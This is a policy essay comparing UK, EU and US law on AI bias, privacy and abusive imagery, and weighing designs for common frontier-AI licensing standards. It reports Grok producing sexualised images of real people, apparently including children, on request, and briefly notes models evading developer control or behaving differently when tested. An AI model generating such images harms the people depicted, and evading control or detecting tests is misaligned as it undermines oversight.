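People who want AI safety to stay narrow often argue that other bodies already deal with bias, privacy and abuse. Peter Kyle said this about bias when he renamed the British institute. The EU, the UK and the US all have many laws on these harms, but most of them bind whoever uses a model, such as an employer or a social network, and regulators tend to apply them after someone complains. The British institute tests the model itself, often before release. Other law can replace that testing only if it requires someone to test.

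### The United Kingdom

Suppose a British employer buys a hiring tool built on Model A, the hypothetical model that marks down applicants from one ethnic group. The Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination in recruitment, and the employer is still responsible if the discrimination comes from software. A rejected applicant can take the employer to a tribunal, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate.

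The developer of Model A is much harder to hold liable, because it never dealt with the applicant. The Act also forbids helping someone else to discriminate, but only if the helper does so knowingly. A developer that has tested its model and found a bias is therefore arguably more exposed to liability than one that has not tested for bias.

Public bodies have a stronger duty, because they must consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty applied even though the police couldn't fully inspect the software, because the manufacturer had kept the training data secret for commercial reasons.

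Data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces, applies to AI developers because they train models on personal data. Ten leading developers have changed their data protection practices, or committed to do so, after the ICO intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. The ICO is now turning to AI agents (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The developers' changes and commitments are the best British evidence for the narrow view of safety, because the ICO secured them without a special AI law. But the ICO's powers depend on the use of personal data, so it has no general authority to require a developer to measure how its model scores job applicants.

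Both programmes Kyle named are voluntary. The Fairness Innovation Challenge is a grant competition, and companies can choose whether to pay for assurance.

### The European Union

Employers in the EU must obey equality law, and data protection authorities can investigate developers much as the UK's ICO can. The AI Act also requires the makers of high-risk products, such as hiring software, to look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination.

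These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

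A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

The Act also covers the developer of the model inside the tool. The developer and the toolmaker must agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide, and the Omnibus added a fine for failing to do so. But this duty, too, has been postponed, and it requires the developer to help the toolmaker comply, not to test the model for bias.

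To check real CVs for ethnic bias, a tester may need to know the applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally makes difficult. Another part of the EU's Omnibus now lets developers of any model use such data when it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. Lawmakers called this work a substantial public interest, but added that the permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

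The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main EU law covering abuse on social media. Every year, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission enforces these duties against the platform, even if another company built the model behind the feature.

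### The United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact. Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact themselves if they find out how a computer scored them.

One lawsuit targets a software vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many companies, and in July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That theory fits the developer of a general-purpose model much less well, because employers haven't delegated their hiring to the developer.

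States and cities do more to address these harms. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over AI lending decisions that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using automated hiring tools. Colorado's 2024 law would have applied to developers too, but the state's legislators replaced it before it took effect. The lender and the employers are each responsible for a particular tool, and none of these measures led to a test of a general-purpose model.

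The US has no general federal privacy law, but the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act covers publication, so a developer can release a model that makes these images without violating the Act.

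### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a photo of a real person and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the person in it. Grok edited the photo and posted the result publicly.

The research group AI Forensics studied images from posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women, according to Computer Weekly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

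Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The estimate does not support so strong a claim, because it comes from a sample and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition. The true figure could be much lower and still be appalling.

Authorities reacted quickly, under several different laws:

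| Authority | Law | Investigation opened | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | X |
| California's attorney general | State law, including rules on deepfake pornography | 14 January | xAI |
| European Commission | DSA | 26 January | X |
| ICO | UK data protection law | 3 February | X and xAI |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | 17 February | X |

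California acted most directly against the developer. Two days after opening his investigation, the attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. X had already limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and, on 14 January, announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

These measures did not end the problem. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on xAI's platform.

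In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers images that users can share with each other, including Grok's posts on X. The Act generally doesn't apply if someone makes the same picture alone in the separate Grok app, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. If a picture made in the app is pornographic, the provider must still use age checks to keep children from seeing it.

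Parliament had already closed part of this gap by making it unlawful, from 6 February, for users to create such an image or ask for one. The ICO can examine the developer's conduct, because its investigation covers how xAI built Grok and whether it had safeguards against harmful images.

Nearly eleven months after opening its case, Ofcom had made no finding against X. The public record of the case, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that the regulator narrowed the investigation to illegal content in October. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography, but this fault was unrelated to the Grok reports and X had fixed it. Before deciding that X broke the law, Ofcom must set out provisional findings and hear X's reply. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

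The European Commission had not decided its case by early December either. It has fined X only once so far, €120 million after a two-year investigation. That fine was unrelated to Grok and partly concerned X's blue check marks, which regulators considered deceptive. X is challenging it in court with the US government's support (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Both would probably oppose any fine over Grok too.

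### A new ban in the EU

The scandal did produce a new law. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. They put the ban into the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that delayed the rules on hiring software, and lawmakers adopted it six months after the scandal. The harm from a biased hiring tool is harder to see than the Grok pictures, because its victims have only a rejection to show for it.

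Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned companies from selling or providing AI systems meant to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic nude or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general tools such as Grok if these images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

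The part about safeguards comes close to a duty to test. The European Union expects safeguards to match the state of the art and to "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and a company can hardly demonstrate this without trying to make its own system produce them. Lawmakers also made clear that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not stop legitimate compliance testing. This matters because in many countries a tester who produced such an image could be committing a crime.

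However, for adults the ban covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, and lawmakers expressly left out pictures of partly dressed people. An app that only puts strangers in bikinis is therefore legal under this rule, although many of the Grok pictures were of that kind. British law on sharing intimate images also covers pictures of people in their underwear.

Enforcement also has a weakness when a chatbot is part of a very large platform, because the regulation makes the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA the "first point of entry" for examining the chatbot. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The AI Office can still investigate independently, but harm is harder to spot early if a company leaves its chatbot out of the report.

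On 3 December, a day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It was too soon to judge the ban, but it will probably be harder to enforce against small anonymous sites than against xAI.

### Would a test before release have caught it?

A simple test would almost certainly have found the problem. A tester could have asked Grok in plain language to undress a hundred consenting adults in photos, and counted how often it complied. Users with no training found that it would.

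Finding the problem might not have been enough, because xAI could have run this test itself at any time. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. The company had also advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator. Vergnolle concludes that the safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, xAI could easily have guessed the result of a test it ran alone.

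X also already had a duty to assess such risks. In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and so belonged in the assessment. Her argument is persuasive, since users used Grok by replying to a post. The Commission has not yet ruled on it.

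The EU's Code would have offered little protection. xAI signed its safety chapter in 2025, and the chapter lists images like Grok's among its examples of risks. But apps that undress people are years older than Grok, so xAI could have argued that the risk was not specific enough to models like Grok. Training the image generator may also have taken less computing power than the Act's threshold, and the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet.

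The British case is more surprising because the security institute's remit included part of this harm all along. In his letter on the new name, Kyle listed child sexual abuse among the crimes the institute would work on, but its early tests in that area covered only text.

Supporters of a narrow scope can fairly point out that including a harm in a safety regime did not prevent it in the Grok case. The case is better evidence for outside testing than for adding more harms to safety rules. If an independent tester had reported in autumn 2025 that Grok undressed strangers in images on request, xAI could not have claimed that it didn't know, and regulators would have had in January the evidence they spent months gathering. Someone would still have needed the power to make xAI act on the report.

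### Who has to test the model

| Harm | Who can be liable afterwards | Who must look for it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and nude images of real people | Users and platforms; in the EU, also the company that provides the AI system | In effect, providers in the EU since December 2026 |
| Misuse of personal data in training | Developers, in the EU and the UK | Developers there, when the risk to people is likely to be high |
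| Discrimination in hiring | Employers, and sometimes the maker of the hiring tool | Nobody has to test the model, unless a developer treats the risk as systemic under EU rules |

The claim that other law covers the harms left out of safety is strongest for privacy in the EU and the UK, where regulators can act directly against the developer. For sexual abuse, other law works reasonably well for punishing users and removing images. It did not cover the model itself until December 2026, and it still doesn't in the UK or under US federal law.

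The case for including a harm in AI safety is weakest for discrimination, because other law already addresses it. Employers in the EU, the UK and the US can be liable for biased decisions, and from December 2027 makers of new hiring tools in the EU will have to check them for bias before selling them. But if several toolmakers build on the same model, each would have to find the same flaw separately.

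A public body could test each widely used model and publish the results, so that others would not have to test it themselves. Britain's equality regulator could do this instead of a security institute. Employers would then find it much harder to say that they hadn't known about problems the tests had found.

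## Whether common standards are still possible

A single government could pay for public tests of every widely used model. Holding rival developers in several countries to one standard is harder, because their governments would first have to agree on it. If a group of states required a licence to release a frontier model in their territory, they would have to settle what a developer must show to get one. The EU, the UK and the US would start from different lists of harms.

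American federal law contains no such list, but two states have written one. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage what legislators call *catastrophic risk*.

In the table, "required" means developers must assess the harm, and "studied" means government scientists work on it. "Excluded" means the government has said its scientists will not focus on it, and "silent" means the text or remit doesn't mention the harm.

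| Harm | The Code (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Required | Studied | Studied (chemical and biological) | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Required | Studied | Studied | Required, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Required | Studied | Studied (guidance since October 2026) | Required |
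| Manipulation | Required | Studied | Silent | Silent |
| Discrimination | Required only if the developer finds it systemic | Excluded | Silent | Silent |
| Ideological slant | Silent | Excluded | Studied in Chinese models only | Silent |
| Abusive images | Required only if the developer finds them systemic | Studied in part (child sexual abuse) | Silent | Silent |

CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in every column, so they are the obvious risks for a common licence to cover. The EU and the UK might want to add manipulation. No two columns list the same duty or programme of work for discrimination or ideological slant.

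### How two American states define a catastrophe

California and New York define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion.

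The legislators' test excludes discrimination without naming it. A model that unfairly rejects 20,000 job applicants causes thousands of small incidents, none of them fatal. Slanted answers and abusive images fail the test for similar reasons.

The agreement on cyberattacks is also narrower than it looks in the table. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital and approves each step himself. The Code's description of cyber offence covers this, because the model has made the attack easier for a malicious person. Under the two state laws, the developer could argue that the attack doesn't count because a human was overseeing the model. A common standard would therefore require governments to agree on the definition of each harm as well as its name.

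They would also have to agree on some dull but important numbers:

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | No minimum | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Publication of the safety framework | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions |
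| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The European rules cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the two US states' rules do not. However, the states have stricter publication requirements than the Code. None of these differences concerns fundamental rights.

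New York's law includes the provision closest to a licence. A large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years. But the statement only covers matters such as who owns the company and whom officials can contact, and a developer can file one without passing any safety test.

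New York's original law differed from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and by the end of March she had signed a version that closely follows California's, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. So governments can align their rules within months if they want to. But the EU and the US disagree about which harms to cover, a dispute that California and New York did not have.

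### Which developers signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google, while agreeing to sign, warned of unintended consequences from parts of the AI Act.

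Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said it supported AI safety but found other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter, which includes discrimination and fundamental rights and is the part Washington might be expected to dislike most, but refused the parts on copyright and transparency. This is surprising if scope is the main obstacle to common standards. Less than a year later, xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination. The most likely explanation is that the Code lets a developer consider discrimination and then dismiss it, whereas Colorado's law would have imposed a duty that xAI couldn't dismiss.

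Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained of legal uncertainties and measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Neither complaint is specifically about rights, although a lawyer would surely count the meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities" among the Code's uncertainties.

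Meta must still obey the Act, and its position has mattered more since it released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, a decision that affects how it has to file in Europe. Meta had signed the White House's voluntary accord a month before the release, so it evidently doesn't object to every common commitment, though it may prefer one without penalties.

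### One framework for two laws

OpenAI has gone furthest in treating the European and American rules as a single standard. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the company's safety framework under California law and the public summary the Code calls for. Its four risk categories are the Code's four specified risks, and California's three fall within them.

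For some of these risks, OpenAI's framework is specific enough to suggest what a licence could require. For CBRN, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the top tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. A government could adopt these tiers and add the safeguards required at each tier.

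OpenAI gives manipulation much less attention. It calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not for this one, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This may be right, since an influence operation depends on how people use a model over weeks. But the Code requires tiers and an estimate for all four risks, and its exemption from tiers doesn't apply to manipulation. OpenAI's public text therefore appears to fall short of the Code, unless the full version that goes to the AI Office contains more.

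Even this thin treatment is probably due in part to Europe. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI revised its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI covered manipulation again in a separate document written to satisfy regulators. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A legal list of risks can clearly change a company's written policies, but its effect on the company's testing is less clear.

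OpenAI's four categories do not include fundamental rights, and the framework does not explain why. OpenAI may have considered discrimination under the Code and concluded that it wasn't systemic, but the public can't tell. In July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, OpenAI described in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) how it had aligned its practices with the EU's rules. The document covers testing, cybersecurity, watermarks for AI-generated media, and the company's work with the British and American testing bodies, but does not mention discrimination, fundamental rights or manipulation.

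The omission isn't due to difficulty in drafting. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template framework based on the Code. The template's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, but the template still treats the four specified risks as the primary categories, so a company could adopt it without doing much about rights.

Other developers' frameworks are also narrow. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025. These frameworks focused mainly on CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour risks, though some developers considered others.

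Two groups have compared company practice with the Code directly. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the third draft, which already listed discrimination only as a risk for potential consideration. The Future of Life Institute's later *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) used the final text. It compares the Code's measures on matters such as release decisions and responsibility for risk with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also includes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lists no framework for any of them.

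The existing frameworks aren't very good even on the risks they cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against criteria for risk management. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score 54%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider couldn't determine whether the company had kept them. A licence that required each developer to follow its own framework would therefore hold rivals to very different standards, most of them low.

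### From Paris to New Delhi

Governments have had several chances to agree since Bletchley. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The UK and the US refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government thought the text contained too little on global governance and national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there and promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias.

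The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The US, the UK and China all endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no binding commitments. The US appears willing to sign a broad text if it can't be enforced, even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

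Scientists have cooperated more steadily. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to build a common approach to safety testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges, according to the British government's announcement, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In November 2024, the two institutes and their counterparts in eight other jurisdictions, including the EU, held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members have since jointly tested open models, models' behaviour in different languages and AI agents.

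In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name also drops "safety", but it describes quite well what the members can still do together. They can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what else counts as safety. The network has a small role in European regulation. Under the Code, which still uses the old name, developers must take account of relevant information from the network when they compile their list of risks, if the AI Office has endorsed the network for this purpose.

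Relations over regulation have been much worse. When the European Commission published the first signatories to its AI code of practice in August 2025, the Trump administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Companies were under some pressure, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but they could refuse, as Meta had.

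That month Trump also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the US barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country, accusing him and others of pressing American platforms to censor. These disputes were mostly about social media, but they matter for AI because a European proposal to protect fundamental rights in frontier models would reach officials in Washington who already suspect that such rules are censorship.

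### A shared core with national additions

Under this design, every participating state would require developers to show that their models avoid the same few harms before granting a licence, and would keep its other rules separate. A developer would have to show in each of these states that its model doesn't give novices meaningful help with a nerve agent. In the EU it would also have to consider discrimination, and to sell to US federal agencies it would have to satisfy them that its model is politically neutral.

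The states would need common tests and a common view of how much risk is acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes reaching these through the institutes, which would agree on the best steps for testing for a particular risk. Each government would then write those steps into its own rules, creating an international standard. The paper compares this to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face when they count fuel rods.

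The chairs of the Code's safety chapter called it a possible "starting point for global standards" in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code also lets signatories rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions, so the EU could adopt a common core without rewriting everything.

European civil society groups would probably object. The drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, and these groups could fear that an international core would make the change permanent. That fear is reasonable, because regulators as short of staff as the AI Office tend to work on what they have promised other governments.

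American officials would object to the additions. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that European rules could affect everyone because the Code applies to the model, and the cost of training makes a developer unlikely to train a separate model for each jurisdiction. CSET regards this as a way for good safety practice to spread, but a White House that wants to keep foreign governments from burdening American companies could see it as a problem.

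The design could therefore fail over a model that passes the core but fails an addition. Suppose Model A is safe except that it marks down applicants from one ethnic group, and the AI Office orders its developer to withdraw it until the bias is gone. If the developer then retrains the model for all its customers, American officials might complain that Europe has used a safety agreement to alter American AI.

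States could avoid this by agreeing that additions to the core may restrict particular uses or require disclosure but may not block a model that has passed it. An EU regulator could then keep Model A out of hiring software while coders kept using it. However, the AI Act lets the AI Office restrict or withdraw a model over any systemic risk, including one to fundamental rights. The EU would have to give up part of that power or promise to use it sparingly, and the European Parliament would be reluctant to agree to either.

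### Accepting each other's tests

Governments could also keep their separate lists and limits but accept each other's measurements. Suppose British testers jailbreak a model and find that it answers 8% of malicious requests. If the EU's limit were 5% and the American limit 10%, the EU would refuse the model and the US would license it, based on the same British result. The developer would not have to repeat the test, and the governments would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

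Countries already recognise each other's certificates for many ordinary products. Accreditation bodies vouch for laboratories and certifiers, and mutual recognition arrangements between these bodies help a certificate from one country gain acceptance in another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how well countries are prepared to govern AI, checks whether a country's accreditation body has signed such an arrangement under IAF or ILAC, two international associations. It also covers whether the country has an agreement with another on regulating AI, and whether it reviews AI services from abroad.

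California and New York have put a small version of this into their laws. California's emergency services office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal text, the state treats it as compliant for as long as it does. Breaking the federal rules then also violates the state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions. New York's version works the same way, except that developers must send the state a copy of each report.

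Because a guidance document is enough, a voluntary federal text could become binding on any developer that chose this route. The clause is a useful model for an agreement between countries because the state that recognises another's rules keeps its own definition of catastrophe and can end the arrangement without negotiating. But it covers only incident reports, and recognising another government's judgement that a model is safe enough to release would take much more trust.

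The tests would also have to be good enough for others to rely on. The Code defines a rigorous evaluation as one whose results are accurate in the test setting, hold in the real world and can be reproduced by others. Reproducibility is the easiest of these to check. A laboratory in Paris could repeat a test from London if it had the same questions, the same version of the model and the same safeguards. But the result may become worthless if the developer changes its filters a week later.

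The US would have trouble meeting the condition for its most important tests. The NSA's hacking tests are classified, so European officials would have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence. The EU's full reports on dangerous models contain trade secrets and would be useful to attackers, so the AI Office couldn't simply hand them over either. The AI Office also isn't an intelligence agency, and allies that share secrets in other fields usually do so through intelligence agencies.

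At first, there would be no British or American test results on discrimination to recognise, because neither country's testers work on it. This is a pity, since a test with matched CVs would work well across countries. It would be harder to share a test for ideological slant, because the political centre differs from country to country.

### One full list

The most ambitious design would put every harm in the table into a single standard. This is attractive because no government would have to accept that its own concern is less important. The standard would cover discrimination for the EU, ideological neutrality for the US, and the shared concerns of weapons and hacking.

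Negotiators could probably produce such a list. The Bletchley signatories listed bias and bioweapons in the same declaration, and the New Delhi text shows that Washington is willing to sign general language. But a licence needs a test that a developer can fail. If governments agree on the word "bias" only because each understands it differently, an official still won't know whether to license Model A.

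Every government would have grounds to object. The Trump administration opposes rules against unequal outcomes that nobody intended, so it would want the discrimination item to cover only direct discrimination. European governments would be reluctant to let a foreign government decide whether a French company's chatbot is neutral. Britain would have to give its institute, or another body, a task that ministers have deliberately kept away from the institute.

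Neutrality would be a much bigger problem if China took part, and an agreement meant to bind rival developers can hardly leave China out. American testers have already measured how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. If the common standard covered political content, the Chinese government could demand that American models be tested against its own list of positions, and question how they describe Taiwan. Both governments have an interest in keeping nerve agents away from terrorists, but they don't share an idea of what a politically neutral answer is.

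A weaker common standard might still be possible. States could set limits only for the harms they agree on and require developers to disclose what they found on the rest. Much of the paperwork already exists. The Model Report that signatories send to the AI Office must contain the system prompt and a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, and the White House accepts the same kinds of document as evidence of neutrality. Developers could add their results from tests with matched CVs and paired political prompts, and each government could draw its own conclusions.

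This design combines a shared core with common disclosure, and it is the best one available. It would give regulators, employers and journalists the evidence that the Code now lets developers keep to themselves, though it wouldn't satisfy people who want governments to keep biased models off the market. The US already demands disclosure from its own suppliers. Developers would resist publishing results that rejected applicants could use in court, so governments would have to make disclosure compulsory.

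### Obstacles other than scope

Even if the EU, the UK and the US agreed to set bias aside and license frontier models on hacking risk alone, they would still have most of their present difficulties.

The clearest evidence on this question comes from September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute. The two governments agree that AI-assisted hacking is dangerous, and both employ people to measure it, but they disagreed over who should see the models first. An EU regulator that relied on British test results would have lost those results too.

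Secrecy would make a common standard hard to verify. The US government hasn't published the framework it uses to examine the most capable models, so other governments can't tell whether theirs is equivalent. The Code requires developers to describe in their own frameworks whether and how government input affects their decisions to release a model. An American company that follows a confidential request from Washington may therefore have to explain the process to the AI Office, which would put it in an awkward position with both.

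Enforcement is just as uneven. The AI Office can fine a company and have a model withdrawn, the British institute can do neither, and the White House's accord has no penalties. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for companies with billions in revenue. Even a strong regulator can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so licensing would have to happen before publication. But a developer in a country outside the agreement could publish anyway.

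Rivalry makes that likely, and the Code contains an example. Developers must protect their models against theft, except for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. But a single open release, in China or anywhere else, can therefore exempt many weaker models in Europe from a security duty. The US government adds to the rivalry by instructing its testing center to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Other governments will be wary of a standard promoted in those terms.

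All this suggests that secrecy, enforcement and rivalry would damage a common standard more than the disagreement over scope would. That disagreement still matters because it keeps governments from starting work on one. Whether sincerely or as an excuse, Trump officials can reject a European proposal as censorship without discussing how to test for bioweapons, and members of the European Parliament can reject an American one because it ignores discrimination.

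Negotiators can avoid that problem by limiting the licence to weapons, hacking and loss of control, and by leaving bias to disclosure and national law. They can't avoid verification in a similar way, because a state that licenses a foreign model has to be able to test it or trust someone who has. In 2026 even close allies managed this only with interruptions.
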